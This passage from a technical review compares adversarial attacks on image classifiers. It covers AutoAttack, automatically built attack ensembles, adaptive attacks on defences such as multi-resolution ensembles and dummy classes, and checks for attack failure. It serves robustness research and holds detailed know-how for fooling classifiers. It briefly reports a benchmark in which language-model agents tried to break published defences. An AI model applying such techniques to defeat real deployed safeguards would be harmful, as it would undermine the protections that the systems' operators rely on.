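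An evaluator who kept PGD and dropped its two predecessors would think that both detectors catch almost all adversarial examples. FGSM fools the classifier less often than PGD, but the detectors rarely catch it. Much of this difference in detection probably comes from the settings, because the largest perturbation budget for PGD was 1,000 times the largest for FGSM, and bigger changes are easier to detect.

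The difference between CW and Elastic Net is harder to dismiss. Elastic Net minimises nearly the same quantity as CW, with an extra penalty on the total size of the changes, and both attacks ran with similar ranges for how confidently the classifier should be wrong. But the detectors caught about three quarters of CW's images and no more than a tenth of Elastic Net's, so in this case Elastic Net, the newer attack, was the one worth keeping.

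The evidence from Puccetti and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that almost any reduction of the attack set can compromise an evaluation. All 22,200 images for each classifier come from the same 100 photographs, so they provide far fewer than 22,200 independent tests. Predicting success was also uninformative for many pairs, since eight of the 12 attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time.

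More importantly, the study looked for groups of attacks by measuring perturbations, and it may have found none only because these measures are poor. Two attacks can make very different changes and still fool the classifier on exactly the same images, which makes one of them redundant. Puccetti and colleagues don't report which images each attack succeeded on. They call their results preliminary, and the safest conclusion is that neither a similar formula nor a similar perturbation is enough reason to drop an attack.

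### Removing parts of AutoAttack

Tests of AutoAttack provide evidence that attacks can sometimes be dropped. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran AutoAttack's four attacks in the usual order and recorded the success rate after each one. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models from published defences. Three models use ordinary adversarial training, and the fourth uses a defence that obscures its gradients.

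The table gives success rates at 8/255, with AutoAttack's random starts on.

| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | ResNet-18, obscured gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% |
| + Square | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% |

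On the first three models, FAB and Square together broke one more image out of 3,000. Under L2, they broke none. Leaving both out would have cut the average model calls per image on the first model from 6,683 to 1,440, and the running time by about 77%.

On the fourth model, Square broke 96 images that the other three attacks all missed. FAB added nothing there either, so it is the best candidate for removal on these models. Random starts and averaging gradients over random transformations made almost no difference on the first three models and sometimes slightly lowered the success rate.

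Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for standard robust models and the full set when an evaluator suspects obscured gradients. A small test can help the evaluator decide whether to suspect them. The fourth model still classified 233 images correctly after the first three attacks, and Square then caused it to misclassify 41% of them. Running Square on ten of the 233 would have produced at least one success more than 99% of the time. Testing a defence that hides fewer adversarial examples would require a larger sample.

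The study also can't show whether the cross-entropy version of APGD is still needed, because it always ran that version before the targeted one. Finding no new successes among 1,000 images doesn't prove that an attack would find none on other images. If 0.3% of all images could be broken only by that attack, a sample of 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. With 100 images, as in the study by Puccetti and colleagues, the chance would be about the same even if the share were 3%.

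### Choosing attacks by what they add

Removing attacks from a suite one at a time shows which ones it doesn't need. A more ambitious approach is to build a suite from scratch out of a large pool of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) does this with a method called AutoAE, which repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most additional images per step of computation.

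Suppose attack A breaks 50 images in 100 steps. Attack B breaks 45 in 100 steps, 43 of which A also breaks. Attack C breaks only 10 in 50 steps, but A missed all of them. AutoAE first selects A, which breaks 0.5 images per step. It selects C next because C adds 0.2 new images per step and B adds only 0.02, even though B breaks more than four times as many images as C on its own.

The method relies on diminishing returns. If an attack breaks nothing new when added to a small set, it also breaks nothing new when added to a larger set that contains the small one. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that, for the model and images used to build the set, AutoAE reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same number of steps. This is the worst case, and the practical results were much better.

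Liu and colleagues started with 11 attacks, counting L-infinity and L2 versions separately, and ended with four for L-infinity and three for L2. The L2 set kept two versions of APGD from 2020 and MultiTargeted, a 2019 attack that aims at several wrong classes in turn. It left out CW (2017) and DDN (2019), as well as the newer FAB (2020). They built each set using a single, fairly weak model, then ran the sets on 45 of the top defences on RobustBench. In all but one case, the sets did at least as well as AutoAttack and another automatically built suite. The gains were often small. On the top CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy fell from 66.58% to 66.53%, a difference of five images out of 10,000.

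### The attack frontier

AutoAE measures success at one fixed budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) extends the idea to all budgets. It runs a pool of minimum-norm attacks on each image and takes the smallest successful change that any of them finds as that image's point on the "attack frontier". Unlike the Pareto Ensemble Attack of Sheatsley and colleagues, the frontier can use a different attack for each image.

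To judge a set of attacks, they take the optimality score from AttackBench and apply it to the set's best result on each image. A set scores 100% if it matches the whole pool everywhere. The selection starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the change with the highest value of

(optimality after the change − optimality before it) / extra queries

A query here is one forward or backward pass through the model. A change to the set of attacks can add a new one or give more queries to one already in the set. If 100 queries for one attack would raise optimality by 1 point, and 1,000 for another would raise it by 3, the first change is better because it raises optimality more than three times as much per query.

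The pool has seven attack methods, most of which can also run from several random starts, and all of which can aim at particular wrong classes. The newest is APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues made by turning APGD into a minimum-norm attack. It shrinks its search radius after a success and widens it otherwise. They chose the sets on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. These are the sets for a budget of 12,000 queries per image:

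| Norm | Chosen attacks and their queries | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero (2024) 8,500, PDPGD (2021) 3,200, FMN (2021) 300 | None |
| L1 | APGDmin (2026) 9,000, PDPGD (2021) 2,700, FMN (2021) 300 | ALMA (2021) |
| L2 | PDGD (2021) 6,100, ALMA (2021) 3,000, APGDmin (2026) 2,900 | DDN (2019), FMN (2021), PDPGD (2021) |
| L-infinity | APGDmin (2026) 7,500, PDPGD (2021) 3,500, FMN (2021) 1,000 | None |

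The newest attack gets the most queries under three of the four norms, so publication date is of some use as a guide. But every set includes at least one attack from 2021. FMN was still selected under L0 and L1, although it gets only 300 of the 12,000 queries. Under L2, an older attack gets about twice as many queries as the newest one.

DDN is the oldest attack in the pool and the only one that no set includes. It had the highest average score under L2 in AttackBench, so even a strong attack can become unnecessary once others cover the same images. DDN may also have been at a disadvantage because it doesn't support random starts.

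On the 13 test models, average optimality was within 0.4 percentage points of its value on the 17 models used for selection, so the selected attacks generalized well. The comparison with AutoAttack depends on the norm. At the standard L2 budgets, the selected sets gave robust accuracy no higher than AutoAttack's on all 13 test models, and 1.5 points lower on average. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the selected set, so an evaluator who never adds new attacks can also overestimate robustness substantially. Under L1, the selected sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models. Under L-infinity, the most common threat model, they did so on only five, and AutoAttack gave robust accuracy 0.2 points lower on average.

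The budget saves less work than it seems to, because someone has to run every attack in the pool on the reference models before choosing a set. Scionis and colleagues count this work separately. Later evaluators can reuse the results, and adding a new attack requires running only that attack.

The pool also contains only white-box attacks that use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can't properly evaluate defences that obscure their gradients. Square broke 96 images on such a defence in the AutoAttack study, but it isn't in the pool, so no selection method can choose it.

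Adding Square might not be enough, because the selection averages over models. If one of the 17 reference models were like the one with obscured gradients and the other 16 were like the rest, Square would break about 0.6% more images on average. It would also need more than 3,000 queries per image on many of the robust models. Selecting attacks by average gain per query could easily leave Square out, even though it would lower robust accuracy by almost ten points on the one model where the other attacks fail.

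### Keep an attack for the inputs it alone breaks

The better rule is to keep an attack, whatever its date, if on at least one reference model it breaks inputs that no other attack in the set breaks. The reference models should therefore include different kinds of defence, with at least one that obscures its gradients.

Removing every attack with no unique successes can remove too many when two attacks are nearly identical. Suppose attacks B and C both break images 6 and 7, and no other attack does. If neither breaks any image alone, an evaluator would remove both and have no attack left that breaks those two images. Removing one attack at a time and recounting avoids this. Once B is gone, C is the only attack that breaks images 6 and 7, so it stays. If B and C are otherwise equal, the evaluator should keep the one that needs less compute, which may be the older one.

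An attack can also add nothing because its code is faulty. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in the attacks they tested for AttackBench. Before removing an attack, an evaluator should check that it works on a model it is known to break.

Zhao and colleagues published average rates but not the images behind them, so this selection can only be rough. Four attacks (PI, RFA, CDA and GAPF) match the best of all 23 on 14 of the 15 targets and reach 99.8% instead of 100% on the other. None of the four came out after 2021, and only PI is the newest in its category. The four were chosen with hindsight, using the same results they are judged on. Liu and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues avoided that problem by testing their sets on models they had not used to select the attacks.

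## What can an attack built for one defence find that a standard suite misses?

A suite chosen by what each attack adds on reference models can still fail on a defence that works differently from those models. The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed or tuned for the defence under test. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues argue that running even the best existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, because researchers have tuned and tested them only against existing defences. On this view, how well an attack fits the defence matters more than when it was published.

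According to the guidelines, evaluators should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Some details may stay secret, such as new random numbers that the defence draws for each image, but its design may not.

### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven obscured their gradients. Athalye and colleagues fully circumvented six of those and partly circumvented the seventh, using a different technique for each cause:

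- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient. If a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest 10, changing 101 to 102 has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The attack runs the real defence to get its output, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step left the image alone.
- Some defences alter the image at random, so the gradient differs each time. The attack averages the gradient over many random alterations, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).
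- Some defences process the image in so many rounds that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. The attack rewrites the search in terms of another variable, which avoids computing gradients through those rounds.

These techniques aren't interchangeable. Averaging does nothing for a rounding step, for example, because the average of many zero gradients is still zero.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and circumvented all of them, although most had already been tested with an adaptive attack. The designers of twelve accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

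One common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, so even a very recent one may be poorly suited to the next.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new tools to attack the thirteen defences. They describe six recurring strategies, such as attacking only the most important component, and none applied to more than seven of the defences. Where gradients were hard to use, query attacks from 2017 and 2018 sometimes worked better. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so the result can't show what share of all published defences would fail. It does show that an adaptive test can be inadequate.

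### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

A more recent case allows a direct comparison with AutoAttack. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, proposed a defence that makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise and classifies the result at many of the network's internal layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines the layers' scores by adjusting them so that no layer or class is favoured, and giving each class its third-highest adjusted score across the layers.

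The defence did well against AutoAttack. Perturbations aimed at a class also tended to look like that class to people, which the paper presented as a side effect of robustness.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and attacked it at 8/255. They used 100 images, and ran each test ten times because the defence is random. The table shows average robust accuracy as they added each change to PGD.

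| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax, which was hiding useful gradients, with a plain average. Zhang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on this simpler copy of the defence, then tried them on the real one.

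On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack's success rate was 52% and the adaptive attack's was over 85%. Both rates include the 36% or so of images that the model got wrong without any attack, so AutoAttack lowered accuracy by about 16 points and the adaptive attack by about 50. With only 100 images, a difference of two or three points could be chance, but the gap between these attacks is far too large for that.

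Plain PGD did better than the newer AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps helped it cope with the randomness. The main components of the final attack were also old. PGD and EOT existed by 2018, and the new loss was of the kind CW introduced in 2017. Zhang and colleagues write that they could analyse and partly break the defence with existing techniques alone. They also conclude that perturbations a person can interpret are not good evidence of robustness.

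Zhang and colleagues first reported robust accuracy near zero, but that version of their attack contained a serious error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's image instead of the original. The total change was about 30.5/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, for which Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program.

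Fort still defends part of the original claim. With correctly limited attacks, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He used a larger model, so the result doesn't contradict the 13.6%. He also argues that some successful attacks change what the picture shows. Most of a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, called one altered picture of a house a road, as the model did. If people see a road too, the image is arguably not an adversarial example. However, Fort gives only two such images, and Zhang and colleagues found others whose perturbations didn't resemble the new class.

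### A class that absorbs attacks

In the previous case, the attacks had poor gradients to follow. A defence can also defeat a standard suite by directing its attacks at the wrong goal. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) doubled a model's classes by giving each real class a "dummy" partner. Training encourages the model to put untouched images in the real class and adversarial ones in the dummy. If the model chooses "dummy cat", the system answers "cat".

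A standard attack tries to make some other class score higher than the correct one:

z_y − (highest score among all other classes) < 0

Here z_y is the score of the correct class. Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat leads to scores of 2 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 3 for dog. The result is 2 − 4 = −2, so the attack has met its goal, but the system still answers "cat". To change the answer, the attack has to beat both classes:

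(higher of cat and dummy cat) − (highest score among the rest) < 0

In the example this is 4 − 3 = 1, so the attack has failed. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack that pushes down both scores at once:

loss = α · L(real class) + (1 − α) · L(dummy class), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c · (z_y − z_dummy)))

The weight α shifts the attack towards lowering whichever of the two classes has the higher score, and c controls how sharply. With c = 1, the scores above give α = 0.12, so 88% of the weight goes to lowering the dummy class's score.

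Yu and colleagues tested DAWA on models that combine dummy classes with three kinds of adversarial training. The table also includes the AutoAttack results that Wang and colleagues published for the same training methods without dummy classes. All figures are robust accuracies at 8/255.

| Dataset and training method | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, DAWA |
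|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

Dummy classes appear to improve robustness in all six cases when the models are tested with AutoAttack. But DAWA lowers the robust accuracy of all six models below what AutoAttack measures for the same training without dummy classes. AutoAttack's measurements are also upper bounds, but they are usually accurate for ordinary adversarially trained models, so any error is unlikely to be large enough to reverse the largest differences. Dummy classes raised PGD-AT's accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images from 82.92% to 88.81%, so they seem to have traded robustness for accuracy,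 the trade-off that Wang and colleagues hoped to ease.

Against this defence, PGD also worked better with cross-entropy than with the CW loss, the reverse of the average result in Croce and Hein's comparison. On the first model in the table, 100 steps of PGD left accuracy at 62.71% with cross-entropy and 73.03% with the CW loss. The CW loss probably did worse because it raises the highest-scoring wrong class, which is often the dummy.

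Wang and colleagues convert dummy answers to real ones outside the network and suggest that this makes attacks harder in practice. But a white-box attacker knows about the conversion and can aim at the final answer, as DAWA does.

### Checking the attack for known faults

Evaluators can test whether an attack, old or new, is working before they trust its result. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six warning signs for attacks that use gradients, each with a remedy:

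| Warning sign | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero or the code returns an error | Approximate the step that causes it |
| Unstable output | The loss changes by at least 10% on average very close to the image | Average over random changes |
| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned another image | Keep the best image |
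| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the improvement in the loss | Change the step size or run more steps |
| Failed transfer | The image fools the simplified model used by the attack, but not the real defence | Include the missing component in the attack |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even with no perturbation budget | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two signs on a few images and fixes any problem before running the full attack, then checks the next three in the results of the full run. If the attack still fails after those fixes, the evaluator runs it on a few images with no limit on how much it can change them.

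Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven published defences, using 100 images for each. They also ran standard APGD with cross-entropy and with DLR. The table gives robust accuracy, and for APGD it shows the lower of the two results.

| Defence | Original attack | Better standard APGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners Take All | 67% | 28% | 9% |
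| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

On four of the seven defences, the better APGD attack came within two points of the repaired attack or beat it. One of these is deep neural rejection, which also uses an extra class to catch attacks, so an extra class doesn't always defeat a standard attack. APGD missed much more on the other three, which made gradients noisy, changed images at random or included a step with no gradient. The full AutoAttack might have done better on those three, since it also includes Square.

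The indicators can't certify an evaluation because, as Pintor and colleagues point out, a stronger attack may exist even when none of them is triggered. A triggered indicator doesn't prove that the robustness figure is wrong, either. APGD without a limit failed on some images for all six robust models they checked, five of them from RobustBench. They call those evaluations unreliable, but didn't produce an attack that lowered the figures.

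### Giving the attack something to find

The active test takes a different approach. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the defence so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For an ordinary classifier, the test works like this:

1. Take an image and make random variations of it, some well within the perturbation budget and some exactly at its limit.
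2. Run them all through the defended model, but stop before the final layer.
3. Train a new final layer to put the original and the smaller variations in one class and the larger variations in another. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the evaluation's own attack on the new model, starting from the original image. Every variation at the limit is now an adversarial example, so the attack has something to find.
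5. Repeat for other images and record how often the attack succeeds. An attack passes with a score of at least 0.95.

The evaluator also tries random changes, about as many as the attack tries. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy. For defences that detect and reject adversarial examples, the attack has to pass two versions of the test, one that requires avoiding the detector and one that requires triggering it. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one of them.

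Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences whose original evaluations were all too weak, and it detected the weakness in eleven. Two of those defences had not yet been broken. For one, the original attack scored only 0.04 on the test because the code let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. For the other, the original attack had not accounted for the defence's detector, and a new attack cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

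The test missed two weak evaluations. One used a sound attack incorrectly, aiming it away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

An attack can fail the test and still be useful. Four of the improved attacks broke their defences but scored below 0.95, which suggests that even stronger attacks may exist.

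One of the thirteen defences also shows why it is risky to drop an attack from a suite based on results from a few models. When Melis and colleagues ran the four attacks in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack one after another on four models, FAB added almost nothing. But on this defence, FAB reduced accuracy to 0.71%, while PGD left it at 32.32% and APGD at 8.16%.

Zhang and colleagues ran the active test on the original evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", and the attack used in that evaluation passed only 60% of the time. The test would have exposed the problem before anyone built a stronger attack. It might not expose a problem with dummy classes, because replacing the final layer also removes the dummies. Zimmermann and colleagues say that unusual defences may need their own version of the test, and dummy classes are probably such a case.

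### Cost, skill and the use of a fixed suite

The main objection to adaptive attacks is that they take expert time, though they don't necessarily take much computation. DAWA reached 32.01% on the first dummy-class model in 100 steps, while AutoAttack took 4,900 steps to reach 58.61%. But someone had to understand the defence before designing DAWA, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate that work.

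In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving language-model agents each defence's paper and code and asking them to break it. One agent broke 75% of 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 real implementations. The best agent on the real implementations broke 21%. These results are from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents could do, because coding agents have improved a great deal since then. Most of the 211 defence papers shortlisted for the benchmark had code that still wouldn't run after a few hours of work.

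Results also depend on who builds the attack, which makes defences hard to compare. A defence attacked by a hurried student may look more robust than one attacked by an expert for that reason alone. Skilled teams can reach similar results, though. Zhang and colleagues combined the work of two groups that had studied "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" separately. On CIFAR-10, one group's attack reduced accuracy to 11.3% and the other's to 13.8%.

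Anyone can verify a successful attack by checking that the finished images stay within the budget and fool the model, whatever method produced them. Fort's discovery shows that this check is necessary. An adaptive attack that finds nothing is much harder to judge, and the indicators and the active test help most in that case.

A fixed suite is still the fairest way to compare similar defences, such as variants of adversarial training, because every model faces the same attacks. It also catches cruder failures with little effort. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler version of their defence that put untouched and adversarial images in completely separate classes. It did very well against the ten-step PGD used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack.

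The cases where adaptive attacks did much better than a suite probably exaggerate how often suites fail, since researchers are more likely to publish a re-evaluation that breaks a defence than one that doesn't. For an ordinary adversarially trained model, a suite may come close to the best known attack. A new kind of defence needs an adaptive attack as well, and the evaluator should count an image as broken if either succeeds. Images that only the suite breaks can also show that the adaptive attack is weak.
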